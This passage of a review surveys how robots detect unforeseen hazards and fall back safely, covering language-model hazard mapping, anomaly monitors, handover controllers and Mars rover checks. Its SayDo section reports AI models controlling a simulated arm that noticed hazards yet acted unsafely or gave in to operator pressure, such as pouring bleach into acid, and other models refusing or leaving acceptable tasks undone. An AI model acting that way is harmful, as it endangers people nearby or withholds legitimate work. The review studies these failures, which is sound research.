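Any of these steps can fail, and the controller enforces the map even where it is wrong. The model may overlook the sign, or choose NEAR, which covers only the sign. The segmentation model may outline the wrong object, and noisy depth readings may put the region in the wrong place. The map can also lag behind the model, because a cell with 200 safe points stays marked safe until more than 200 unsafe ones arrive.

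Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE on 12 tasks in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area, and ran each task five times. In half the tasks, the robot's ordinary controller tried to take it somewhere it should not go, such as past a line of traffic cones.

| Method | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
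| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules from a language model that had not seen the scene | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

Obstacle avoidance was bound to do badly because the researchers chose scenarios where it isn't enough. The comparison with the language model is more informative. The model had the same instructions as CORE but no view of the scene, so it wrote generic rules, such as avoiding hazard indicators. These rules prevented only 5 of the 30 unsafe runs.

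CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 laboratory runs on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Most failures came from detecting or locating objects incorrectly. In one run, the model inferred too strict a rule and blocked a safe route.

Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a guarantee that at least 90% of journeys stay safe, using a detection rate estimated from 100 images of their own experimental settings. They reserve a third of the allowed risk, or about 3.3% of journeys, for situations in which the model can't detect the danger at all. Nobody knows whether such situations are that rare in new environments, so the guarantee doesn't cover unknown hazards.

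### The cost of a slow answer

In the few CORE failures caused by wrong rules, the model produced the right rule, but too late. The model, Gemma 3 27B, takes 4.1 s per image on a server-grade graphics processor. At 2 m/s, the hillside robot would travel 8.2 m in that time. If the model processes one image after another, a hazard that comes into view just after an image is taken may go unreported for 8.2 s. If the model could recognise hazards from 5 m away, the robot would have to drive at just under 0.6 m/s to be sure of stopping in time.

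Faster answers were less accurate. A smaller version of Gemma took 2.2 s but identified unsafe regions correctly in 67% of the test images, compared with 85% for the larger one. Removing the larger model's written reasoning cut its time to 2.8 s but lowered its accuracy on safe regions from 91% to 61%.

Delays can be longer on a cheap robot. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) reports delays of 2.5 to 25.2 s between image and alert on a small wheeled robot that sent its images to outside servers. When delays were long, the warning typically arrived after the robot had acted. The system classified 114 of 125 cases correctly, but the hazards were large printed pictures that filled much of the camera's view.

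### Preparing the fallback: AESOP and FORTRESS

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) presents AESOP, an early approach to this problem. AESOP turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compares it with embeddings from ordinary operation. This takes about 0.05 s, including object detection. Because this check only detects unfamiliarity, a large language model then decides whether the unfamiliar thing is dangerous and, if it is, which fallback to use. The designers define the fallbacks, such as landing in a field. While the language model runs, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach every available fallback.

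In 500 simulated drone deliveries, AESOP always reached the fallback the model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the time the model took to choose reached it 23% of the time, and one that began planning only after the alarm reached it 15% of the time. These figures don't measure whether the model chose the right fallback. In a separate test on written descriptions, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

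The simulation also allowed only 1.5 s for the answer, while GPT-4 with reasoning averaged 18.88 s in the hardware timings. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the simulated drone would fly 47 m in that time. Models have improved since 2024, but any robot that waits for a model's answer needs a way to stay safe in the meantime, and stopping isn't always safe.

FORTRESS, presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does the slow reasoning before there is an alarm. One model marks possible refuges, such as empty flat roofs, during normal operation. Another lists about ten failure modes, such as "Near Human" and "High Temperature". For each mode, the system measures its distance from descriptions of known safe scenes and sets a threshold that most of those distances exceed. If the threshold for "Worker Injury" were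 0.6, a ladder at distance 0.7 would pass, but a person on a ladder at 0.45 would be too close to the failure mode, even if people and ladders were both familiar.

After an alarm, FORTRESS takes about 0.01 s to check a description and 1.28 s to plan a route. It relies on a separate monitor, which the robot must already have, to raise the alarm.

Ganai and colleagues tested the classification on written scenes for boats and cars, and on data from an ANYmal robot in a room under construction. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe cases flagged and the share of safe cases passed. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

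| Method | Boat (text) | Car (text) | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The best FORTRESS version beats o3-mini in every column, but a different version is best in each, and a designer has to choose the embeddings before the robot meets the hazards. Of the three embeddings, Voyage AI's have the highest average, 0.86, compared with 0.84 for o3-mini. FORTRESS has a clearer advantage in speed after the alarm.

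### Mapping hazards before they appear

A robot has more time if it reacts to something that might become dangerous. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Language as Cost*, ask GPT-4o what could go wrong in the current view. It might answer that a closed door could open, or that a seated person could stand up and push back the chair. A smaller model gives each hazard a score s from 1 to 3, and the system raises the cost of the surrounding map cells:

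cost = (s/3) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the hazard and σ sets how far the cost spreads. For a door with s = 3 and σ = 1 m, the cost is 0.61 at 1 m and 0.14 at 2 m. The route planner prefers lower-cost cells, so the robot stays well away from the door if there is room. Each round of inference takes about four seconds, which matters less if the door stays shut until the robot comes close.

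Oh and colleagues ran three scripted scenarios in a simulator, ten times each.

| Method | New danger sign | Door opens | Chair moves back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle map only | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| E2Map, which learns from collisions | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Language as Cost | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

E2Map had to experience each event once before it could avoid it, while Language as Cost avoided all three from the start. But the scoring counted only whether the robot reached its goal without a collision. A robot that kept well away from every door and chair would also have scored 10/10. Keeping that distance would be impossible in a narrow corridor with doors on both sides. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that journeys may take slightly longer when nothing happens, but the results don't show how much longer.

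The researchers also built maps from real-world recordings, in which the system gave a snowy patch a higher penalty because it might be slippery. No robot used these maps to navigate in the tests.

### Hazards between two objects

CORE marks the same regions as unsafe whatever the robot is carrying. For a robot arm, the unsafe regions often should depend on the object it holds, because a cup of coffee is dangerous above a laptop and a wooden cube is not. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes each hazard as a pair of objects and a spatial relation to avoid, which can be above, below, inside, between or collision. For the coffee, the model outputs the cup, the laptop and "avoid above". The system then extends the laptop's outline upwards into a pillar, smooths its edges, and steers the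 cup around it.

Before this, the model decides whether to refuse the task altogether. No route makes it safe to put a metal cup in a microwave.

The simulated tests used three tasks with an avoidable hazard and three harmless variants. Across all six, the arm finished safely in 81.4% of runs with hazard inference and 51.7% with plain obstacle avoidance. On the three hazardous tasks alone, the averages were 65.9% and 3.3%. In five runs per task on a real arm, hazard inference moved the coffee safely every time and a dripping steak four times, while obstacle avoidance succeeded once on each.

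The system takes a single image at the start, so it does not add a pillar for a phone that someone puts down beside the laptop later.

The answer format had a large effect on the results. Given the same images and tasks, GPT-4o wrongly refused 127 of 183 acceptable tasks when it answered in free form, but none when it had to choose from a fixed set of safety functions. In a separate comparison of models, the same functions cut GPT-4o's rate of missed hazards from 25.0% to 7.5%, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.7% to 23.6%. Engineers who replace the model in such a system therefore have to test the new model with the safety functions, even if it performs better than the old one without them.

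### Noticing a hazard and acting safely

In all these systems, a conventional controller enforces the constraint. If a vision-language model controls the robot, it also has to act on the hazards it detects. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests this with eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks. Each instruction is harmless by itself, but something in the scene makes it dangerous to follow. One task is to put away everything that needs to stay cold, which includes a Salmonella culture, but the fridge is for reagents. In another, the only free place for a knife is a child's toy box.

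Alt presented each task in six ways, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. The information that revealed the hazard was always in the model's input, though sometimes in a different form. If the model declined, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times without adding any information about the hazard.

Across six models and 11,480 episodes, including harmless controls, the share of hazardous tasks that ended in the unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The rise came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The three closed models showed no measurable rise. In every setting, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10%, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

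The models had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, then poured the bleach and mentioned the gas in its report. For the open-weight models in particular, a correct answer in text was poor evidence that the model would act safely when controlling the robot arm.

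Models still often failed to notice hazards when they controlled the robot step by step. In those settings, they flagged the hazard in 55% of unsafe episodes and never mentioned it in 32%, compared with 90% and 3% in the settings with a single answer. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because the program that classified the episodes received less of the model's output in the step-by-step settings. The percentages also cover only unsafe episodes, so they don't measure how often models notice hazards overall.

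The form of the input also mattered. In the candle task, a curtain hangs a few centimetres above the wick. Models lit the candle in 57 of 60 episodes when they judged the gap from a photograph and gave a single answer, but in only 14 of 60 when they controlled the robot from a text log that stated the curtain's height.

Pressure from the operator accounted for 41% of all unsafe episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 step-by-step episodes, but complied in 54 more after the operator insisted. The GPT models never complied under pressure, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless step-by-step tasks unfinished, partly because some movements failed in the simulator.

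These results favour separating the judgement of danger from the control of the robot, as CORE does. An operator's arguments can't make a controller ignore an unsafe region on its map. This separation might have prevented many of the episodes in which the model flagged the hazard but went ahead. But restricting where the arm moves doesn't address hazards such as mixing bleach with acid, so the controller would need other kinds of constraint. Alt suggests a monitor that checks each pour or placement against the laboratory's records.

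SayDo's tasks ran only in text, images or simulation, with the models set to low reasoning effort. Another language model scored the single answers, and its scores matched Alt's labels in 48 of 50 sampled cases. But it had rated only three of those 50 answers unsafe, so the check gives little information about how reliable its unsafe ratings are.

### Whether the robot still needs a hazard list

The argument for dropping the list is that the systems handled traffic cones and people on ladders without an engineer writing a rule for either. Ganai and colleagues argue that dangerous scenes vary endlessly in detail but mostly fall under a limited number of abstract failure modes. Their classification generally improved as language models supplied more failure modes, up to 50, and then levelled off.

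But those modes are themselves a hazard list, generated by a language model. The list for the hillside robot might well include "ground collapse", but that wouldn't help at the crust, because the object detector would label it as dry soil and CORE would mark it as safe to drive on.

Designers also decide what the robot can do with an inference. Sotomi and colleagues linked each response to keywords such as "firearm" and "obstruction", and the system treated a scene as normal if its description contained none of them. CORE's four terms can mark a place as forbidden but can't express an instruction to cross slowly or test the ground with one wheel. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues note that their relations don't cover hazards that grow with exposure time or depend on earlier actions. FORTRESS plans its own routes to safety, but people specify the kinds of refuge it looks for.

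A pretrained model therefore acts like a much larger hazard list, compiled from what people have written and photographed. An assessor can't read through it to find what is missing. The tests so far don't cover these gaps, because they all use dangers that people already describe in words.

| Test | Examples of hazards | Text or simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP | Leaking bleach bottle, burning roof | 20,791 written scenes, 500 flights | Quadrotor demonstration |
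| FORTRESS | Caution tape, person on a ladder | Written scenes, simulated drone | ANYmal data, quadrotor demonstration |
| Language as Cost | Opening door, moving chair | 30 runs | Recorded data only |
| CORE | Traffic cones, forklift | 60 runs | 30 runs |
| Object-to-object risk fields | Coffee over a laptop, fork in a toaster | 30 runs for most tasks | 5 runs in each of 3 scenes |
| SayDo | Bleach and acid, candle under a curtain | 11,480 episodes | None |

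Alt describes the SayDo hazards as common knowledge in laboratory and household safety training. The tests were also set mostly indoors or in urban areas, where a model can recognise signs, cones and other familiar objects. The example closest to a natural surface hazard was the patch of snow in the recordings by Oh and colleagues, and people often write about the dangers of snow.

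## Trials on moving robots: whether the alarm comes in time

In a trial, unlike on a recording, an alarm can change what the robot does by making it stop, turn or back up. Researchers can then measure whether the robot acted in time, how often it acted for no reason, and whether it started moving again afterwards.

### From a default behaviour to an informed one

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes an early system of this kind. The robot used a neural network to predict collisions from camera images. Such a network can give a confident but wrong prediction for an image unlike its training data, so an autoencoder also checked each image for novelty. When an image was novel, the robot ignored the prediction and reverted to a cautious default behaviour.

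Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, object that autoencoders often raise too many alarms, because they learn from images alone and not from what the robot did in response. They also think a robot should choose its recovery according to what set off the alarm. Their system retrains an existing navigation network so that it summarises each image as a set of uncertain features, each with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training rewards features that help predict the human driver's action and penalises those that stray from a standard normal distribution. The penalty for one feature, which also serves as the novelty score while the robot drives, is

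KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A feature with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.9 scores 0.03, while one with μ = 3 and the same σ scores 4.5. The system adds up the features' scores and compares the total with a threshold from conformal calibration. It then works out which parts of the image raised the score most. If these are on the left or right, the robot turns the other way. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent movements in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it asks a person for help.

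Wang and colleagues tested this on Spot, a four-legged robot, in 20 trials for each kind of failure, triggering each failure after about eight seconds of normal driving. For comparison, they ran a "blind" version that raised the same alarms but picked its recovery movements at random. A trial counts as handled if the robot recovered or, where recovery was impossible, correctly asked for help.

| Failure | Alarm raised | Handled, informed recovery | Handled, blind recovery |
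|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images go black | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Dead end | 20/20 | 19/20 | 15/20 |
| Blocked path with a way out | 20/20 | 15/20 | 11/20 |
| Moving obstacle appears close by | 18/20 | 17/20 | 11/20 |

The two versions would have scored the same if the evaluation had counted only alarms, but they differed in how often the robot recovered after one. The difference is clearest for moving obstacles, where the informed version recovered in 17 of the 18 trials with an alarm and the blind version in 11 of 18. The informed version's failures on blocked paths came from spurious highlights in the image, which steered the robot back into the trap.

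The training data contained only successful drives, so all of these failures were new to the network. But the researchers chose the failures and gave the robot movements suited to them. For example, turning away works for a pedestrian on one side, but it would do little for a robot whose wheels are already on a crust.

Every trial contained a failure, so the trials can't show how often the alarm goes off falsely. A separate test of ordinary path following suggests that the retraining reduces performance only slightly. The retrained network succeeded in 90% and 80% of runs on two tasks, compared with 90% on both for the original. The trials also don't measure lead time, because the reported times, such as 2.2 s for moving obstacles, run from the first alarm to the end of the recovery.

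### Separating known failures from new ones

A robot can also choose its response based on whether it has encountered the problem before. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a robot that reads industrial gauges. A wrong reading can hide dangerous pressure in a plant, though it doesn't damage the robot.

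They trained two world models, neural networks that predict what the camera will show next. One learned from 14 videos of successful readings and the other from 14 videos of known failures, such as a gauge partly hidden by equipment. Conformal calibration sets a threshold for each model's prediction error. If only the failure model's error is above its threshold, the detector reports a success. If only the success model's error is too high, it reports a known failure. If both are too high, the video resembles neither set, and the detector reports an anomaly.

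The test anomalies were glare, shadows and blur, none of which appeared in training or calibration. With thresholds at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the detector correctly classified 41 of 45 successes, 34 of 37 known failures and 48 of 53 anomalies. Ho and colleagues preferred this setting after comparing seven scores and three thresholds on the same test videos, so the detector may do somewhat worse on new videos.

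On average, the detector reached its decision 1.8 to 3.5 s before a human observer did. But these times come from the 95th-percentile threshold, at which it detected only 41 of the 53 anomalies. No single setting achieved both the reported accuracy and the reported lead over the observer.

Ho and colleagues then ran the detector on a real Spot. After a known failure, the robot recorded the gauge and returned to it at the end of the round. When an image was too blurry, it zoomed in and tried again. Each classification took about three minutes, mostly because the models ran on an outside computer and the network was slow. That delay is usually acceptable for reading a gauge, but for a hazard on the robot's path, it would make a three-second head start over a human observer useless.

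### A humanoid that monitors its own movements

A falling humanoid has far less time. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, monitor the internal sensors of a Unitree G1 humanoid 50 times a second. Their network learns from simulated runs in which nothing goes wrong. For each sensor channel, it outputs an expected value μ and a standard deviation σ, and the score for an actual reading x is

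ℓ = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (x − μ)²/(2σ²)

A reading 0.5 away from its expected value scores 1.0 if the channel normally varies a lot (σ = 1) and 11.1 if it hardly ever varies (σ = 0.1). A deviation that is ordinary in a swinging arm can therefore be alarming in a joint that should be still.

The monitor raises an alarm if any one channel's score, or the average over all channels, goes well above its highest value during calibration. In simulation, using the most deviant channel worked better than using the average, because most faults disturbed only a few channels. An optional check flags any reading outside its normal range. After an alarm, the robot carries out a response its designers prepared, such as a safe stop, a controlled fall or a recovery movement.

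Munn and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on three one-minute runs of the real robot and then carried out 78 trials. In 63 of them, they introduced a fault or disturbance, such as a push, a collision, an extra load, a failed motor, a delayed signal or sensor noise.

| Monitor | Anomalous runs detected (of 63) | False alarms (of 15 normal runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |
| LSTM-VAE (a recurrent autoencoder) | 18 | 2 |
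| RAPT | 54 | 1 |
| RAPT with normal ranges | 56 | 1 |

The simple ranges caught two runs that the learned model missed, without adding any false alarms. The only false alarm came during a deliberately difficult ten-minute run. The 15 normal runs each lasted ten minutes or less, so together they lasted at most 2.5 hours. The observed rate was therefore at least 0.4 false alarms an hour, or about three in an eight-hour day.

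The network's training data contained no faults, but the researchers chose between designs using simulated faults similar to those in the trials. The trials therefore mostly tested kinds of fault that the design already suited. More interestingly, RAPT also flagged an error that the researchers hadn't staged and that had produced no other warning. While they were setting up the robot, it detected that the control settings for the wrist joints were too weak. Nobody knows how many similar errors it missed.

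The counts are per run and don't show how long before a fall each alarm came. RAPT's calculation takes only 1.6 ms, so most of the delay is the time a fault takes to disturb the readings. A push changes them almost at once, but a slowly weakening motor may take much longer to do so. The trials also measured only detection, so they don't show how often a stop or controlled fall prevented damage.

### An off-road alarm trained on human judgement

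Training a camera-based alarm requires deciding which approaching ground counts as dangerous. In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) took that judgement from people who supervised a Husky, a four-wheeled robot, off-road. The danger has usually been developing for some time when a supervisor takes over, so three annotators reviewed each recording and marked the first moment at which continuing along the planned path would lead into the hazard. The alarm has to learn the median of their marks, called the "onset".

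The network takes in the camera image, especially the strip of ground the robot is about to cross, along with the robot's speed and the curvature of its path. It divides the next four seconds into eight half-second intervals and outputs, for each, the chance p that an onset occurs in it if none has occurred earlier. The risk score is the chance of at least one:

s = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₈)

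If every p is 5%, s is 34%. Training exaggerates these chances to compensate for the rarity of onsets, so s ranks situations by danger but is not a true probability. A CUSUM then adds up scores that stay well above the site's usual level. On the same scores, an alarm based on single frames detected 53 hazards, and the CUSUM detected 85.

Kang and Seo trained the network on 163 takeovers at six sites and tested it on 142 at five others. They allowed every method about ten false alarms an hour.

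| Method | Hazards detected (of 142) | More than 2 s before takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the terrain's appearance (SALON) | 24 | 13 |
| Predicted failure along the planned path (PAAD) | 26 | 19 |
| Predicted roughness plus novelty (WVN) | 26 | 17 |
| CUSP, trained on the moment of takeover | 34 | 24 |
| CUSP, trained on the onset | 85 | 64 |

The novelty detector caught 20 of 50 hazards at the one site where bushes and tree trunks blocked the way. It caught only 4 of 92 at the other four sites, where the danger usually came from side slopes and banks that looked drivable. CUSP caught 45 of those 92. These results from real terrain support the objection that unfamiliar ground and dangerous ground are different things.

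The time between alarm and takeover is a conservative estimate of lead time because the supervisor prevented the failure, so harm was still avoidable at the takeover, at least for someone who could steer as well as brake. The hillside robot needs 1.3 s to stop from 2 m/s, including its reaction time, so a warning of more than 2 s, which CUSP gave for 45% of the hazards, would be enough. But if a robot's only fallback is to stop and it is already sliding down a side slope, stopping may no longer prevent harm even before the takeover.

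The alarms were late by another measure. The median alarm came 3.7 s after the onset, and only 22% of all hazards set off an alarm within 3 s. However, the annotators knew that a takeover was coming, so hindsight may have made the danger seem obvious earlier than it would have to anyone at the time.

The actual rate of false alarms ranged from 7.3 to 12.9 an hour across the sites. Overall, there were about 32 in 3.4 hours of normal driving, or 9.4 an hour. Most alarms were correct because the same test included 142 hazards, but most would be false where hazards are much rarer.

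All five test sites were new to the detector, but slopes and vegetation were not new kinds of hazard. At the three sites where a person drove by remote control, the detection rate levelled off at about 60%, even when the researchers allowed more false alarms. Kang and Seo suggest that the missed hazards may have been rare in training. A ground-level camera also can't show a ditch behind a crest until the robot reaches the crest.

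CUSP's alarm never changed the robot's commands, so the trials tested only its timing. At sites where a driver controlled the robot remotely, the researchers had to reconstruct the "planned" path from where the driver later went. Nobody has measured how many of the 64 early alarms would have led to a safe stop.

### Warnings from contact and from sight

RAPT's alarms were rarer and more reliable than CUSP's. This is expected because RAPT's sensors measure the robot itself. A joint that doesn't move as commanded is direct evidence that something is wrong, whereas a slope that looks risky may be safe. The comparison is rough because the robots and hazards differed, and Kang and Seo chose their false-alarm rate in advance.

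*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison on a fixed robotic crane. The team recorded 240 runs, in some of which the load was struck or a motor weakened. They measured every run with motor encoders and precise motion tracking, and also with ordinary cameras alone, which are poor at revealing a weak motor even when the crane is in full view. They scored detectors by average precision, and a random signal scores 0.17 on this test. AESOP, the language-embedding detector described earlier, fell from 0.47 with the precise measurements to 0.24 with the cameras, and a simpler statistical detector fell from 0.40 to 0.22.

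But contact signals come late and often leave the cause uncertain. Munn and colleagues gave a multimodal language model the sensor data from 16 detected failures. It diagnosed them better when they added a single camera image, which helped it distinguish a collision from a motor fault, and it then named the right cause first in 12 cases. The model made these diagnoses after the failures, so they could help an engineer but not the robot.

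Designers can make the robot respond differently to the two kinds of signal. If the hillside robot gets 9.4 false visual alarms an hour and stops for a minute each time, it loses over nine minutes of every hour. If it instead drives at half speed for ten seconds after each alarm, it loses about 47 seconds an hour, and it needs only about a third of its usual stopping distance while it crosses the doubtful ground. It can then come to a full stop only when its internal sensors raise an alarm, which is more likely to be real.

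Contact can also improve what a robot learns from sight. When training CUSP, Kang and Seo checked how far the robot tilted in the four seconds before each marked onset. They gave full weight to onsets with unusually strong tilt, less to those with moderate tilt, and none to those without any. The alarm did not use the tilt sensor when it was running. When they gave all onsets equal weight, the alarm detected 45 hazards instead of 85.

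### Handing over to a safety controller

Instead of only raising an alarm, a monitor can hand the robot to a different controller. Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, tested this on a four-legged robot that was learning to cross a forest as it went. Their system, CogRun, resembles the Simplex design. A learning controller drives as long as the robot stays in a preset safe set, which here requires that

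- the nearest obstacle is at least 1.2 m away
- the height of the robot's body is within 0.15 m of 0.3 m.

When the robot leaves this set, a safety controller that doesn't learn takes over. It combines a route planner with a controller derived from physics, and Cai and colleagues say its safety can be verified. Once the robot is back inside the set, the learning controller resumes and learns from how the safety controller handled the situation.

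The height condition detects both a stumble and a leg in a hole under leaves. But the switch happens only after the robot has left the set, so the limits must leave enough room to recover. The hillside robot can stop within 1.2 m from about 1.7 m/s, but not from 2 m/s. Phan and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by calculating the necessary distance from the speed.

Cai and colleagues compared CogRun with three other systems over 20 trips each on a forest path with loose stones. A dead zone is a place the robot can reach but can't handle safely.

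| System | Lost balance | Collided | Entered a dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 |

CogRun completed 19 of its 20 trips. The other three systems can also hand control to a safety controller, so the handover alone doesn't explain this result. The difference may come from how CogRun learns, which includes blending in the safety controller's past actions as the robot nears the edge of the safe set. The comparison didn't include a trial without a safety controller, so it doesn't show how much the handover contributes.

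CogRun's one failure is the most relevant to unknown hazards. The safe set limits only distance and height, so the robot can stay within both limits while walking into a place it can't get out of. Such a danger doesn't trigger the handover to the verified controller, so that controller can't help.

### When stopping causes the harm

Stopping a robot can be dangerous, though many monitors do it on the assumption that a stationary robot is safe. Tsai and colleagues give several examples. A robot carrying a hot drink may spill it on someone if it brakes hard, one that lets go of its load may drop it on a foot, and one that freezes in mid-step may fall over.

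In one cited experiment, a robot arm carried water. When the controller ignored the movement of the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 s, but the water tilted by 22.3° and spilled. Taking the liquid into account lengthened the stop to 0.87 s and reduced the tilt to 5.3°. A mobile robot braking evenly from 1 m/s would travel 7 cm further in the longer stop. That extra distance matters little if the alarm comes early enough, but if a person were standing 5 cm beyond the point where the quicker stop would end, the gentler stop would cause a collision.

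False alarms also become dangerous if the fallback can cause harm. Suppose a robot carries drinks all day, stops for 9.4 false alarms an hour and spills a drink in one stop out of ten. False alarms would make it spill almost one drink an hour. The acceptable false-alarm rate for a detector so depends on what the robot does after an alarm, and designers can't determine that rate from recordings.

The best fallback depends on the situation. A humanoid that can't recover its balance may do less damage with a controlled fall than by trying to stay upright, so Munn and colleagues prepared one. FORTRESS looks for refuges in advance because a drone can't hover indefinitely. A robot that backs up, as in InFeR, returns over ground that supported it a moment ago, but a person may have stepped there since.

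Tsai and colleagues propose how to test such responses, using water in place of hot drinks and a padded obstacle in place of a person:

1. Vary the load, the grip of the floor, the free space and the moment when the response begins, and find the latest moment at which a safe recovery is still possible.
2. Let the robot decide for itself when to act, and compare its choice with that limit.
3. Include combinations that nobody used in development, to see whether the robot relies on a recovery that no longer works.
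4. Measure contact, spills and balance, and record any human help as a rescue and not as a success for the robot.

By this standard, a robot passes if it puts the drink down safely, even if it never delivers it. With three loads, three floors, three clearances and four starting times, the full procedure would cover 108 combinations. Five runs of each would take 540 trials, more than twice as many as in the crane study. None of the trials described here varied the fallback's conditions so systematically.

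### What a few staged trials can support

Rates estimated from a few trials are very uncertain, so the table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the trials in each row were independent and equally difficult.

| Result | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with ranges detects an anomalous run | 56/63 | 78–95% |
| RAPT raises a false alarm in a normal run | 1/15 | 0.2–32% |
| InFeR escapes a blocked path | 15/20 | 51–91% |
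| CUSP detects a hazard | 85/142 | 51–68% |
| CogRun neither falls nor collides | 20/20 | 83–100% |

A robot that completes 20 trips without a fall or collision could still have one on one trip in six in the long run. The uncertainty for CogRun is probably greater, because the robot was learning from one trip to the next. If it happened to learn something useful on the first few trips, that helped on all the later ones. A second robot starting from scratch might learn more slowly and fall.

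Comparisons between two versions of a system can be more convincing, but only if the difference is large. With moving obstacles, informed recovery scored 17 of 18 and blind recovery 11 of 18. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 4% of the time. On blocked paths, the scores were 15 and 11 of 20, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about a third of the time. The trials therefore give fair evidence that informed recovery helps with moving obstacles, but little evidence about blocked paths.

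A handful of trials can still reveal a serious weakness. Ho and colleagues found in very few runs on the real robot that a classification took three minutes, which no accuracy figure from recorded video would have shown. If a robot rolls into two of its first five test holes before the alarm sounds, its designers don't need a confidence interval to know they have a problem.

More runs with the same kinds of hazard would narrow these intervals but would not show how the monitor handles a new kind. Munn and colleagues' 63 anomalous runs cover about 11 kinds, from pushes to sensor noise. If the monitor always detects some kinds and always misses others, repeating each kind a hundred times would confirm which of the 11 it detects, but there would still be only 11 examples for estimating whether it would detect a twelfth.

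## Records from robots in service: Mars rovers and field robots

NASA's Mars rovers have the longest public record of the unstaged hazards that robots meet in service on natural ground. Opportunity drove 45.16 km in 15 years and Curiosity drove 19.75 km in its first six years, according to *Improved Planetary Rover Inertial Navigation and Wheel Odometry Performance* (2019).

Nobody can rescue a rover on Mars, so its operators have a strong reason to investigate whatever stops it. Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007) explain in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that engineers can't repair broken hardware and that radio signals take 8 to 42 minutes to make the round trip. Operators usually send commands once per sol (Martian day), so the rover has to detect problems by itself during a drive.

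### Two layers of checks

Even people find Martian ground hard to judge. On sol 399, Opportunity's twin, Spirit, reached 100% slip on a 16° slope and made no progress. A few metres further on, it slipped only 20% on a 19° slope, though its operators could see no difference between the two surfaces.

Operators therefore set safety limits for each drive. These include no-go zones, maximum slip, time limits, and thresholds for suspension angle and motor current (Lamarre and Kelly, 2024, *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility*).

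On Spirit and Opportunity, such limits formed the lower of two layers of protection. The upper layer mapped the terrain ahead from stereo images:

1. It divided the ground into 20 cm cells and fitted a flat disc 2.6 m across, slightly wider than the rover needs to turn on the spot, to the ground around each cell.
2. It compared the slope of the disc, the roughness of the ground and the largest step in height with preset limits, such as 20°, 7 cm and 20 cm.
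3. It gave the cell the worst of the three resulting scores.
4. It scored dozens of possible paths by the cells they crossed and chose the best, or ended the drive if even the best was too poor.

If each score falls linearly from 100% at zero to 0% at its limit, a cell with a 5° slope, 1 cm of roughness and an 18 cm step scores 75%, 86% and 10%. The cell's rating on the map is the lowest of these, 10%, so that a gentle slope can't offset a large rock.

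The lower layer reacted to events as they happened, comparing tilt, suspension angles and motor currents with their limits eight times a second and stopping the rover when a reading went out of range. Opportunity's operators added the suspension check in April 2004, three months after landing, because they worried about small depressions they couldn't see in advance. On flat ground the suspension hardly moves, so a sudden change suggests a wheel has dropped into something. The rover could then back up several metres and continue with its terrain mapping switched on.

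Other designers have chosen a similar arrangement. *A GNC Architecture for Planetary Rovers with Autonomous Navigation Capabilities* (Azkarate, Gerdes and colleagues, 2019) describes a European Space Agency prototype that combines a camera-based obstacle detector with limits on slip, orientation and motor current. In *Enabling Commercial Autonomous Space Robotic Explorers*, Li and Liu (2019) think the difficult part of terrain assessment is now judging properties such as how much load the ground can bear, rather than its shape. The lower layer has to deal with those properties.

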